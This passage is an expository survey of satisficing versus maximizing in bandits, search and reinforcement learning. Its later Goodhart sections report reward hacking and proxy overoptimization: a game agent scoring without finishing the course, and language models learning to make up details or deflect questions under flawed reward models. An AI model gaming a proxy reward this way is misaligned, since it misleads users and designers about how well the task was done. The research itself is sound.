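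A moving level can also fail to reach the optimum because of how the agent responds to it. Börgers and Sarin (2000), in *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, studied an agent that keeps no averages. The agent becomes more likely to repeat an action if its latest payoff is above S, and less likely if it is below S. S moves toward the payoffs the agent gets. This can help, because when S is too high, the agent becomes less likely to repeat even the best action. But Börgers and Sarin found that moving S also causes lasting departures from maximization through probability matching, which means choosing each action about as often as it is the best one.

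For example, suppose an agent chooses between two actions, exactly one of which pays off each time, the left one 70% of the time and the right one 30%. The best policy is always to choose left, but left fails 30% of the time, and each failure is below S and makes the agent more likely to choose right. In a simple version where S stays fixed between 0 and 1 and every payoff shifts the probabilities by the same proportion, the agent ends up choosing left about 70% of the time. It then succeeds 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time instead of 70%. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent avoids this because it compares S with each action's accumulated record, in which a few failures of a good action hardly matter.

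### Why both regrets can't be minimal

An agent that keeps looking for the best option has to keep trying options that may not be good enough. Suppose S = 0.6 and the radio uses an algorithm that has low standard regret on every bandit problem. By Lai and Robbins's bound, it must send at least 26 more messages on the 0.5 channel each time the total number of messages grows tenfold. Each adds 0.1 to satisficing regret, which therefore grows by at least 2.6 per tenfold increase and never levels off. The roughly 400 extra messages on the 0.65 channel add nothing, because that channel is good enough.

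Suppose the radio uses an algorithm with constant satisficing regret whenever S is reachable. It can then send only a limited expected number of messages on the 0.5 channel, so it can't rule out that this channel is the best one. For example, if it drops a channel after five or more failures in the first ten messages and uses the 0.7 channel from then on, it will drop a 0.8 channel about 3% of the time. Each such mistake adds 0.1 to standard regret for every later message, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of messages and reaches about 3,300 after a million.

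Even a well-placed level doesn't resolve this conflict. With S = 0.675, an algorithm with low standard regret on every problem must still keep testing the other channels, because it has no guarantee that S separates the best channel from the rest. To avoid that exploration, it would have to assume that S does, and then it would do badly whenever the level was too low.

A maximizer unavoidably incurs 2.6 units of satisficing regret for each tenfold increase in the number of messages, or about 16 over a million messages if that rate held from the start. A satisficer that settles on the 0.65 channel incurs about 50,000 units of standard regret over the same million messages. If rewards above S have any value at all, maximizing may be worth the small amount of satisficing regret it adds. The satisficer's advantage matters more when a shortfall is much worse than a missed gain, or when the exploration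 a maximizer can't avoid risks something more serious than a lost message.

### Good enough on average

Liam Schramm, a researcher in Ortner's project, proposes a way to resolve this conflict in a poster in *Science 4 Technology* (2026). Schramm notes that earlier work required every action to reach the aspiration level, and suggests requiring only that the agent's policy reach it on average. According to the poster, the project's algorithms then achieve both near-optimal satisficing regret and near-optimal standard regret.

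The radio example shows why this could work. Once the agent knows that the 0.7 channel is good, it can send up to half its messages on the 0.5 channel and still average 0.6. If it has found only the 0.65 channel, it can send up to a third. Under the logarithmic bound, a maximizer needs to send only about 26 messages on the 0.5 channel between the 1,000th and the 10,000th message, or 0.3% of the total. If the agent spreads these out at random, its policy stays above S at every step and the exploration adds no satisficing regret.

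This doesn't help early on, before the agent knows a good channel. It also requires S to be below the best average. With S = 0.7, any use of another channel brings the policy's average below S.

The poster contains no theorems or proofs, and no paper with them seems to have appeared by early December 2026. An agent that chooses between a good channel and a bad one by coin toss meets the poster's new criterion, just as it meets Michel and colleagues' definition read literally. That may be fine for a foraging animal, but a good average over all patients does little for a patient who receives an inferior treatment because a hospital is still exploring.

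### Satisficing first, optimizing later

*Sat-EnQ* (Çiftçi, 2025) has the agent satisfice early in training and maximize afterwards, with the aim of making deep Q-learning more stable. In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates Q, the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. It learns by moving each estimate toward a target, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted highest Q in the next state. Early in training the estimates are noisy, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. The updates then carry this error back to earlier states.

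Sat-EnQ puts a ceiling on the target:

target = reward + γ × min(highest Q in the next state, B + m).

γ is the discount factor, B is a running estimate of what the agent has actually achieved from the next state, and m is a fixed margin. B + m serves as an aspiration level that rises as the agent improves, and estimates above it count only as much as the level itself. Four small networks learn in this way. A larger network then learns to reproduce their average and continues training with Double DQN, an ordinary maximizing method.

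Çiftçi tested Sat-EnQ on three small standard tasks, with ten runs per method and 10,000 to 20,000 training steps. DQN is the basic form of deep Q-learning.

| Task | Measure | DQN | Double DQN | Sat-EnQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the goal on a slippery 8 × 8 grid | success rate | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) | average return | 249 | 287 | 354 |
| CartPole | failed runs | 50% | 40% | 0% |
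| Swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot) | success rate | 95% | 90% | 0% |

The results on the first two tasks favor satisficing first. When Çiftçi trained the small networks without the ceiling, the failure rate rose back to 50%, which suggests that the ceiling matters and not just the use of several networks. But ten runs are few. Even if a quarter of all runs failed in the long run, ten in a row would succeed about 6% of the time. The CartPole numbers are also odd. The highest possible return is 500, and a run counts as failed if its return is below 250. If all ten runs were between 250 and 500 with an average of 354, the reported standard deviation of 122 would be close to the largest possible, so nearly every run would have had to end near 250 or 500.

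On Acrobot, Sat-EnQ had the worst possible return, −500, in every run. Çiftçi attributes this to the cautious updates, which prevented the exploration needed to find rare rewards. The agent resembles Gilboa and Schmeidler's realistic decision maker without ambition because its aspiration level follows what it has already achieved. Its margin of 0.5 is tiny on a task where the other methods averaged between −75 and −80. The later maximizing phase did not improve the return, although Double DQN without the satisficing phase succeeded in 90% of its runs.

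## When stopping short is the best use of limited time and information

Gilboa and Schmeidler's decision maker keeps raising the aspiration level so as not to miss the best option, which makes sense if searching is free and takes no time. If examining each option takes time or money, an agent that wants the highest payoff after subtracting what it spends on searching should stop earlier. Its best rule often has the same form as Simon's, which is to take the first option that reaches a set level. On this view, satisficing is optimization that accounts for the time and money spent searching.

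### The price of one more offer

Suppose a searcher sees offers one at a time, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and pays c to see each one. If the best offer so far is z, the next one is better with probability 1 − z, and when it is better, the improvement averages (1 − z)/2. The expected gain from one more offer is therefore (1 − z)²/2. The searcher should continue while this is greater than c, and the two are equal when

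z = 1 − √(2c).

With c = 0.02, the searcher should accept anything above 0.8. One offer in five is that good, so the search takes five draws on average. The accepted offer averages 0.9, and subtracting 0.02 for each of the five draws leaves 0.8. With c = 0.005, the acceptance level rises to 0.9 and the search takes ten draws on average. As c falls to zero, the acceptance level approaches 1. If c is zero and the number of offers is limited, the searcher will look at all of them and take the best, so the satisficer becomes a maximizer.

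Someone who simply needs 0.8 makes the same choices as this searcher at c = 0.02, but not when c is lower. On a computer 100 times faster, c might fall to 0.0002. The searcher who takes c into account then holds out for 0.98 and looks at 50 offers on average, while the one who needs 0.8 still looks at five.

The calculation also requires the searcher to know c and the distribution of offers. If no offer exceeds 0.75, a searcher who has calculated a level of 0.8 will keep paying for new offers forever. Simon's house seller avoids this by starting with a high acceptance level and lowering it over time.

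### Where people stop

The experiments with sums written in words, which Dean, Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin published in 2011, show how people's levels compare with the optimal ones. The students had the information that optimal search requires. Their instructions included a graph of the distribution of values, which averaged about $4 and never exceeded $35. Each list had 10, 20 or 40 sums, with either three or seven additions and subtractions per sum.

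In the version that tracked changes of selection, the random moment that decided a student's payment was more likely to come early than late. A student who pressed the submit button had stopped searching. When they changed their selection, 68 of the 76 students moved to a better sum much more often than chance would explain. Dean and colleagues used these students' decisions to estimate the value at which a student was as likely to stop as to continue.

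| Sums in the list | Level with short sums | Level with long sums |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

These levels correctly classify 78% to 90% of the decisions to stop or continue, depending on the setting. A fixed time budget fits much worse, because students who found a good sum right away stopped early. Dean and colleagues also tested whether students looked at every sum but made arithmetic mistakes. Even assuming very large errors, that model predicted students would miss the best of 40 long sums 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time.

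The students satisficed, but the levels at which they stopped only partly followed the optimal search model. In the model, the level is lower when sums are harder to evaluate, and the students' levels were lower for long sums at every list length. But the students' levels also rose with the length of the list, while the optimal level doesn't depend on length, because one more look brings the same expected gain whether 5 or 35 other sums remain.

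The discrepancy is easier to judge in money. With values that average $4, a level of z is optimal if evaluating one more sum costs about 4e^(−z/4) dollars. This calculation ignores the random deadline, and it implies that a short sum cost students 37 cents in a list of ten and 8 cents in a list of 40. It is hard to see why the same kind of sum would cost so much less to add up in a longer list.

The random deadline also made later selections less likely to count, so the optimal level fell during a round. Dean and colleagues found no sign of this decline in people's choices. A fixed level conflicted with 24% of the comparisons that tested it, and a falling level with 32%.

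They suggest that students may have carried over a rule of thumb from everyday life, where people don't know in advance what is available and a long list is a reason to search more. The levels for short sums fit this idea. The best sum averages about $11.70 in a list of ten and $17.10 in a list of 40, and the students' levels were about $2 lower. That looks like Simon's aspiration level, which adapts to what the chooser can expect to find.

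Part of the rise may come from the method, though. Dean and colleagues counted a student as having stopped only if the selected sum was not the best in the list, and such sums tend to be worth less in short lists. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure and also found a mixture, with a stopping rule that combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

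### An endless supply of arms

A reinforcement learner usually pays for looking in lost reward, because it can't use the best arm it knows while it tries another. How much this matters depends on how soon it needs good results. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, represent this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A loss t steps from now counts only γ^t as much as a loss now:

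discounted regret = expected sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γ^t × (R* − R(t)),

where R* is the best arm's average reward and R(t) is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.99, the whole future counts as much as 1/(1 − γ) = 100 undiscounted steps.

Their simplest example has infinitely many arms. Each arm has a fixed reward, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and one pull reveals it exactly. Thompson sampling never pulls the same arm twice here, because some untried arm is certain to be better than the best one found so far. The agent therefore keeps earning 0.5 per pull on average, and its discounted regret is 1/(2(1 − γ)), or 50 for γ = 0.99.

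Satisficing Thompson sampling aims at the first arm within a tolerance D of the best. Here that means settling for the first arm above 1 − D. The search costs at most about 1/(2D), and after settling the agent loses D/2 per step on average, so

discounted regret ≤ 1/(2D) + D/(2(1 − γ)).

The bound on regret is lowest at a tolerance of D = √(1 − γ), where it equals 1/√(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, the tolerance is 0.1 and regret is at most 10. For γ = 0.9999, regret is at most 100, while Thompson sampling's regret is 5,000.

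An agent that maximized its expected discounted reward would do almost the same thing as the satisficer. Its best policy is to settle for the first arm above (1 − √(1 − γ))/γ, which is 0.909 for γ = 0.99. Its regret is then about 9.09, against 9.13 for the satisficer with a tolerance of 0.1. In this problem, satisficing amounts to optimization that counts the reward lost while searching. Thompson sampling does badly because it looks for the best arm, which is a poor way to maximize discounted reward when that arm is out of reach.

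Russo and Van Roy also use the term satisficing regret, but not for the shortfall below a fixed level that other bandit theorists count. They compare each reward with R* − D, and rewards above this level make up for rewards below it. Lowering the standard by D at every step reduces the total by D + γD + γ²D + …, so

discounted regret = satisficing regret + D/(1 − γ).

For the satisficer with γ = 0.99 and D = 0.1, the last term is 10, so its satisficing regret is about −0.9. It is negative because the arm the agent settles on averages 0.95, more than the 0.9 it would accept. The agent's behavior doesn't affect the last term, so anything that lowers one regret lowers the other by the same amount. By this measure, satisficing is not a separate aim, and D only affects what the agent tries to learn.

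When rewards are noisy, the algorithm draws a plausible average for each arm it has tried, based on the evidence so far. It pulls the first of these arms whose draw is within D of the best possible reward. If none is, it tries a new arm. In simulations with 250 arms and a tolerance of 0.05, its loss per step initially fell much faster than Thompson sampling's.

This advantage is temporary if the number of arms is finite. Without noise, Thompson sampling would lose about 125 by trying all 250 arms, and then nothing more. An agent that settles for the first arm above 0.95 loses about 10 during its search and 0.025 per step after that. By this rough calculation, Thompson sampling catches up after about 4,600 steps.

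Satisficing also works well with generalizing across options. Russo and Van Roy simulated a choice among 400 options, modeled on ads on a website. Each ad's value depended partly on features it shared with other ads and partly on the ad itself. Over the first 50 steps, satisficing Thompson sampling averaged a reward of 1.21 per step. A version of it that ignored the shared features averaged 0.79, and ordinary Thompson sampling, which used the features but kept trying new ads, averaged 0.67.

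### Counting bits

"The first arm within D of the best" is only one possible target. To compare targets, Russo and Van Roy borrow from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with how far one can compress a message if some loss of detail is acceptable. The environment takes the place of the message, and the target action takes the place of the compressed version. The rate-distortion function is

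R(D) = the smallest I(target; environment) for any target whose average loss is at most D.

I is the mutual information, which here measures the average number of bits an agent must know about the environment to act on the target.

Identifying the best of a million equally promising arms takes about 20 bits. If their rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, identifying the first arm with a reward above 0.9 takes only 4.7 bits, and it would take the same number for a billion arms. That arm's reward is 0.05 below the best on average. The minimum for the same average loss is about 2.9 bits. To reach it, the agent replaces the threshold with a random choice of target, in which an arm's probability falls exponentially with the gap between its reward and the best.

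But the target that needs the fewest bits can be a very poor choice, because bits measure how much the agent has to know, and it loses more reward finding out some things than others. With the 2.9-bit target, satisficing Thompson sampling would nearly always pull a new arm, because the target is spread over so many good arms that it is almost never one of the few already tried. With the 4.7-bit target, it settles after about ten pulls.

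Russo and Van Roy allow for this with the information ratio Γ, which is roughly the squared loss per bit that the agent learns about its target. If I is the target's mutual information with the environment, then

discounted regret ≤ (target's average loss)/(1 − γ) + √(Γ × I/(1 − γ²)).

A bad target can make Γ infinite. But in some problems, such as choosing among a moderate number of arms, Γ has an upper bound that holds for every target, so it makes sense to minimize bits.

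### Letting the agent choose its target

Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, have the agent recompute its target at every step, as its beliefs change. The designer sets one number, β, and the agent finds the target that minimizes

bits about the environment + β × expected squared loss.

The agent picks arms at random when β is near zero, and targets the best arm, behaving like Thompson sampling, when β is very large. In simulations with up to 250 arms, agents with intermediate values of β settled on good arms sooner than they could have found the best one.

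Some values of β even led the agent to the best arm sooner than Thompson sampling did. Arumugam and Van Roy argue that if the agent tolerates a loss smaller than the gap between the two best arms, it still ends up with the best arm but has easier targets along the way. The comparison somewhat favors their method, since they could try many values of β and then pick out the successful ones, while Thompson sampling has no such setting. They also tested a version that adjusts β automatically, which clearly helped when rewards were 0 or 1 but helped only slightly when rewards were normally distributed.

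The guarantee is weak for long runs. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives it for K arms and T steps as

regret ≤ √(2K × R(D) × T) + 2T√D,

where D now limits the squared loss. With D = 0.0025, which corresponds to a loss of 0.05, the second term alone allows a loss of 0.1 per step, twice what the designer was willing to accept.

Arumugam and colleagues brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning in 2024. An earlier version for MDPs required the agent to plan with a model of its environment, which is impractical in large problems. Their 2024 agent uses a neural network to represent its uncertainty about Q, the future reward from each action. At every step, it considers several plausible versions of Q and computes a target action for its current state, with β again setting the trade-off. Arumugam and colleagues compared it with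 an agent that draws one plausible Q at the start of each episode and follows it, which is Thompson sampling applied to whole policies.

Two of the three test tasks used small grids where the agent could see only its surroundings. One grid had a single goal, and the other was a corridor with several goals that gave larger rewards the farther away they were. In the third task, ConfluenceSwim, three rivers met at the starting point, and swimming up the one with the strongest current earned the largest reward.

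Changing β produced a range of behavior, as intended. On ConfluenceSwim, some agents settled for a smaller reward by swimming up an easier river. With one value of β, the agent learned to swim up the hardest river sooner than the Thompson-style agent did.

These experiments show little more than that the method can work with neural networks. The corridor results come from only three runs per setting. The agent needs extra computation at every step, and the designer has to tune β separately for each problem, which requires already having a good idea of what performance is possible. Arumugam and colleagues left large-scale tests to future work, and none seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

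### When there is always more to learn

Later work covers the case where no fixed target is good enough. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, define the bit-equivalent of a reward level as the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach it. This is the rate-distortion function with a required reward in place of an acceptable loss. They call an environment open-ended if an agent can keep improving in a way that requires new information at a steady rate.

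Most standard bandits are not open-ended. With 1,024 arms, for example, ten bits are enough to specify any choice. Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment amounts to an infinite row of switches. Each switch has an unknown value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. At every step, the agent turns on any number of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus noise.

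About 16% of the switches are worth turning on. An agent that knew the first 100 perfectly would earn about 8.3 per step from them. Thompson sampling draws a random value for each untried switch and turns on those with positive draws, again about 16%. These draws are unrelated to the switches' real values, so each switch it turns on lowers the reward by 1 on average. With 100 untried switches, the agent loses about 16 per step, and the loss grows without limit as switches are added.

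An agent that only ever considers the first 100 switches avoids this disaster but eventually has nothing left to learn. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent succeeds if it starts with a few switches and adds more on a suitable schedule. The number of switches must keep growing, like the aspiration level of Gilboa and Schmeidler's ambitious decision maker, but for a different reason, and it must not grow too fast. The designer still has to supply the schedule, and the theory covers only bandits.

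Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proposes a rule for when to raise the target. The agent starts with a coarse description of its task that lumps together similar states and actions. The error in its estimate of future reward is then at most

(learning error + abstraction error)/(1 − γ).

The learning error is the error the agent could still remove by working longer with its current description, and the abstraction error comes from the description itself. When the learning error becomes smaller than the abstraction error, the agent switches to a finer description. Rosas found that this method gave nearly optimal results on small standard tasks, even though the agent ignored much of the detail in states and actions.

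### The cost of working out where to stop

None of these methods accounts for the effort of choosing the stopping point. Arumugam and Van Roy's agent considers 64 plausible environments before every pull and makes up to 100 passes over every arm in each. With 250 arms, choosing one arm can take 1.6 million updates. The agent's objective includes the bits of information the agent needs about the environment, but not this computation.

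An agent could also include the computation in what it optimizes, but as Simon pointed out, this gives it a harder problem, which itself takes computation to solve. Including that computation creates another problem, and so on without end. To act at all, the agent has to stop at some point without having shown that it is the best point to stop.

I think—

therefore I pay: that could be the motto of this objection. It is a strong objection to the claim that agents calculate their optimal stopping point. It is weaker against the claim that they stop close to it, because a rough level often does almost as well as the exact one. For the searcher who pays 0.02 per offer, the results are as follows.

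| Level | Average number of draws | Average offer accepted | Result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

A searcher with a level of 0.7 would gain only 0.017 by switching to the exact level. Working out the exact level isn't worthwhile if it takes as much effort as looking at one more offer. A level that is much too high loses far more than one that is somewhat too low. Finding this out took a calculation, but the searcher didn't have to do it.

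### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian built a theory on this last point in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They call an agent bounded optimal if no other program for the same machine would achieve a higher expected utility in the same environment. A program's expected utility already reflects the time it spends calculating, so that time doesn't have to be accounted for separately and there is no regress.

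In the search example, a program that first computes the exact level, giving up one offer to do so, scores 0.78. A program that accepts anything above 0.7 scores slightly more, 0.783. The best program accepts anything above 0.8 and scores 0.80 without calculating anything. A bounded-optimal agent can therefore be a satisficer that simply accepts the first offer above a fixed threshold.

Russell and Subramanian give the example of a mail-sorting machine that has to choose a bin for each letter before time runs out. A slower recognition program reads addresses more accurately but may finish too late. Finding the best program is rarely feasible for anything complicated, so they also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, once the problems are complex enough, it does at least as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as any program does on the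 original machine.

This also works when the deadline is unknown. The machine can run programs in sequence, with running times of 1, 2, 4, 8, and so on, and use the last finished result. If the deadline turns out to be t, a machine four times faster will have finished a program that takes at least t units of time, so it loses nothing by not knowing the deadline. The standard is itself a kind of satisficing, since it accepts any program that is good enough up to a constant factor.

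A programmer still has to find the program and decide when to stop looking for a better one. But the programmer searches only once, and the program may run millions of times. The program is also only as good as the assumptions about its environment. If offers become much easier to inspect, the program with a level of 0.8 will still stop after five on average, even though it should now inspect more.

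Bounded optimality thus keeps Simon's distinction between satisficing and optimizing, but as a distinction between what the agent does and what its designer does. The agent takes the first option that is good enough, and the designer, or natural selection, does any optimizing.

Cognitive scientists apply the same idea to people. In resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in a 2020 paper, researchers derive the best mental procedure for a task given the mind's limited computing power. They then compare that procedure with what people do and revise their assumptions about the limits where the two differ.

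In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2014) argue that people may be right to decide after considering very few possibilities. Suppose someone bets on one of two outcomes and can imagine examples of each outcome in proportion to how often it really occurs. If the first outcome's probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a guess is right 50% of the time, a bet based on one example 67%, and a bet based on three examples 70%. Knowing the probability exactly raises this to only 75%. If placing a bet takes ten seconds and imagining each example takes one more, someone who bets on the first example that comes to mind maximizes the number of bets they win per hour, even though they seem to be settling carelessly.

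This kind of explanation needs independent evidence about costs, because nobody can observe the cost of thinking directly and almost any stopping point is optimal at some cost. The students who added up sums are harder to explain this way, since the same kind of sum would have to cost 37 cents in one list and 8 cents in another. A resource-rational theorist could add another cost, such as regret, which Dean and colleagues mention as a possible reason to search more in longer lists. With enough such additions, the theory would fit any behavior. Simon's adaptive level has the same weakness unless someone specifies what it adapts to and how fast.

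## What maximizing does to an imperfect reward

The trade-offs described so far assume that the reward measures what the designer wants, but often it doesn't. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites a racing video game in which an agent reached a high score without completing the course. The score was a proxy reward, a measure that usually tracks what the designer wants but can diverge from it. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

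The main safety argument for satisficing is that the option with the highest proxy reward is often one that the proxy overrates. An agent that settles for a merely good score might therefore serve the designer better, or at least do less harm. Whether it does depends on how the proxy differs from what the designer wants.

### One thousand options

Suppose an agent has 1,000 options, whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent sees only a proxy score, which is the true value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. The highest proxy score is then about 4.6 on average. Because true value and error vary equally, each contributes half of that score on average, so the top-scoring option has a true value of about 2.3.

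The proxy badly overrates this option, but the option is still very good. A satisficer that picks at random among options scoring above 1.8, about the top tenth, gets an average true value of only 1.2. Maximizing does better here, even though half of the highest score is error.

The errors could instead follow a Cauchy distribution, which also looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails. Half of the errors still lie between −1 and 1, but about one in 300 is above 100. Among 1,000 options, around three have errors that large, while the highest true value is only about 3.2. The option with the highest score is therefore almost always the one with the largest error, and it is about as good as an option picked at random. The table shows the average true value of the agent's choice for these two kinds of error and for a perfect proxy.

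| The agent picks | No error | Normal error | Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| at random from the top half | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| at random from the top quarter | 1.27 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| at random from the top tenth | 1.75 | 1.24 | 0.33 |
| at random from the top hundredth | 2.64 | 1.87 | 0.03 |
| the top option | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.01 |

With Cauchy errors, the satisficer does far better than the maximizer, but only if its level S is moderate. At S = 100, the proxy enormously overrates every acceptable option. The satisficer's advantage also depends on choosing randomly among the acceptable options, since an agent that takes the one with the highest score gets the same 0.01 as the maximizer.

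Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an error heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. In one of their models, the agent picks at random among options with a proxy reward of at least S, which they note could describe a satisficer. If the errors are independent of the true values and have much heavier tails, raising S eventually brings the average true value of the agent's picks back down to that of a random option. If the errors have light enough tails, as normal errors do, this average keeps rising with S as long as better options exist.

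The designer can't measure the errors without knowing the true values, but the proxy's own distribution gives a clue, since heavy-tailed errors would normally make the proxy heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues applied this test to reward models, which are neural networks that score a language model's answers. Developers train them on people's choices between pairs of answers, then optimize the language model for a high score. One open reward model, Starling 7B, gave light-tailed scores to 16,000 texts written by another model. An automated search for high-scoring texts reached only 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. These results are reassuring, but a sample of 16,000 would probably miss a huge error that affects one text in a million.

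### Why the true reward can fall

Harder optimization sometimes does harm with language models, which it would never do if errors were always light-tailed and independent of the true values. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues used most of these labels to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

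With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell as the proxy reward went up. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold reward followed the formula

gain = d × (α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far the chosen answers depart from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

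The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, but d grows very slowly with n. If the gain peaked at n = 1,000, it would be only 9% lower at n = 60,000 and would not reach zero until about 50 billion answers per question. Over-optimization matters more in reinforcement learning, which can move a model much further from its starting point than sampling can.

Independent normal errors can't explain the fall. Such errors make high proxy scores overstate the true value, but a higher score still means a higher true value on average. Gao and colleagues suggest that the proxies learn rules that stop working under strong optimization. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may learn to always score longer answers higher, and the language model then produces answers that are far too long.

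In this case the error depends on the kind of answer. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains the fall, because the open reward models they tested seem to have light tails. They give a small example in which the proxy is exact for very good and very bad options, but has a normal error with standard deviation 2 for options whose true value is between −1 and 1. The highest scores then nearly always go to mediocre options with large positive errors. As the threshold rises, the average true value should approach 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because options at the upper end of the mediocre range need the smallest errors to pass it. Either way, no amount of selection leads to the very good options. With 1,000 options, the top-scoring one has an average true value of about 0.4.

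The effect of maximizing also depends on whether the overrated options are rare or common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, where the average true reward before any optimization is 0.31. When the proxy overrated two rare and poor outputs, a flexible optimizer first raised the true reward to 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40 when pushed harder, while a more restricted optimizer ended at 0.60. When the proxy overrated an output that was already common, even the restricted optimizer lowered the true reward to 0.04. A satisficer would be no safer in the second case, because it is likely to pick a common option with an inflated score.

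More recently, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that the gold reward had leveled off by the end of reinforcement learning rather than collapsed, although 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not reflected in the gold reward. The study used two gold models from different families, with a judge from a fourth family as a check.

That share is less alarming than it looks, since it is also 50% in the example with normal errors, where maximizing is the right policy. It is more worrying that the language models learned either to make up details about things that don't exist or to deflect factual questions. One proxy rewarded confident details, another rewarded a show of diligence, and neither checked facts.

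The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described methods that train a language model directly on people's choices.

### Stopping before the fall

If optimizing a proxy makes the true reward rise and then fall, one remedy is to stop before it falls. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues looked for a rule for when to stop in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They first tested how common the fall is in small MDPs, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems. For each MDP, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two to make proxies of varying quality. The true reward fell at some point in 19.3% of the experiments.

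Their explanation is geometric. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. Each policy is then a point in a many-dimensional space, and the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. A reward corresponds to a direction in this space. If the proxy's direction is 30 degrees away from the true reward's, moving the policy straight in the proxy's direction raises the true reward too. Once the policy reaches a side of the shape, it can only move along that side, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

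The stopping rule follows from this picture. Let θ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. If the agent is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward could be as large as φ + θ, and the true reward can fall once that exceeds 90 degrees. This happens when

proxy gain per unit of change in the policy < sin θ × the gain when moving straight in the proxy's direction.

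With θ = 30 degrees, the agent should stop when the proxy is rising at less than half its full rate.

The rule limits optimization without an aspiration level because it depends on how fast the proxy is rising, not on how high it is. This is an advantage over a fixed S, because a designer who sets S = 0.8 has no particular reason to believe that problems start above 0.8. The slope shows when the agent has to start making trade-offs that the proxy might score incorrectly.

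In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of problem. It guards against a fall in any true reward within the angle θ, though most of these would have kept rising, and four-fifths of the experiments had no fall to prevent. If the real angle is larger than θ, the rule fails and the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it where avoiding a fall is essential, which seems right.

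### Thresholds in language models

A designer can also hold some criteria to a threshold and keep maximizing another, as in a constrained MDP. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) does this for language models with SITAlign, which changes how a model chooses each next word and requires no retraining. One of its tests maximizes helpfulness while holding harmlessness to a threshold. The reward model for harmlessness gives scores from −36 to 0. GPT-4 rated about 90% of answers scoring above −12 as harmless, so −12 seemed a good enough threshold.

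SITAlign did better on its main criterion, helpfulness, than a method that maximizes a weighted sum of criteria. When GPT-4 compared each method's answers with a baseline model's, SITAlign's share of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% higher. The weighted-sum method did better on harmlessness. Raising SITAlign's harmlessness threshold lowered helpfulness, while the gains in harmlessness soon leveled off.

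SITAlign's threshold gives less protection than the term implies. The method applies the average rule, which requires only that the expected score be above −12, so some answers can fall below it. The threshold itself lets through about one harmful answer in ten. In the main comparison, SITAlign had to match or beat the baseline's harmlessness only half of the time. Most importantly, it still maximizes a proxy for helpfulness, which can also have errors. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimization.

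A threshold that exists only in the instructions gives even less protection. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can hold a quantity at a target. It ran two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps per model on each task. After every step, the model received the current state and its reward. In some tasks the reward fell if a quantity went too far above or below its target, as with body temperature.

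Both models largely succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often began well and then pushed one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both close to their targets for about 40 steps, then pushed the second more than 220 units above its target. In a worse run, the second quantity was already 287 units too high by step 28. The model then added 10 units to it, then 15, then 20, and so on with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was adding 325 units per step, and the quantity was 10,984 units above its target.

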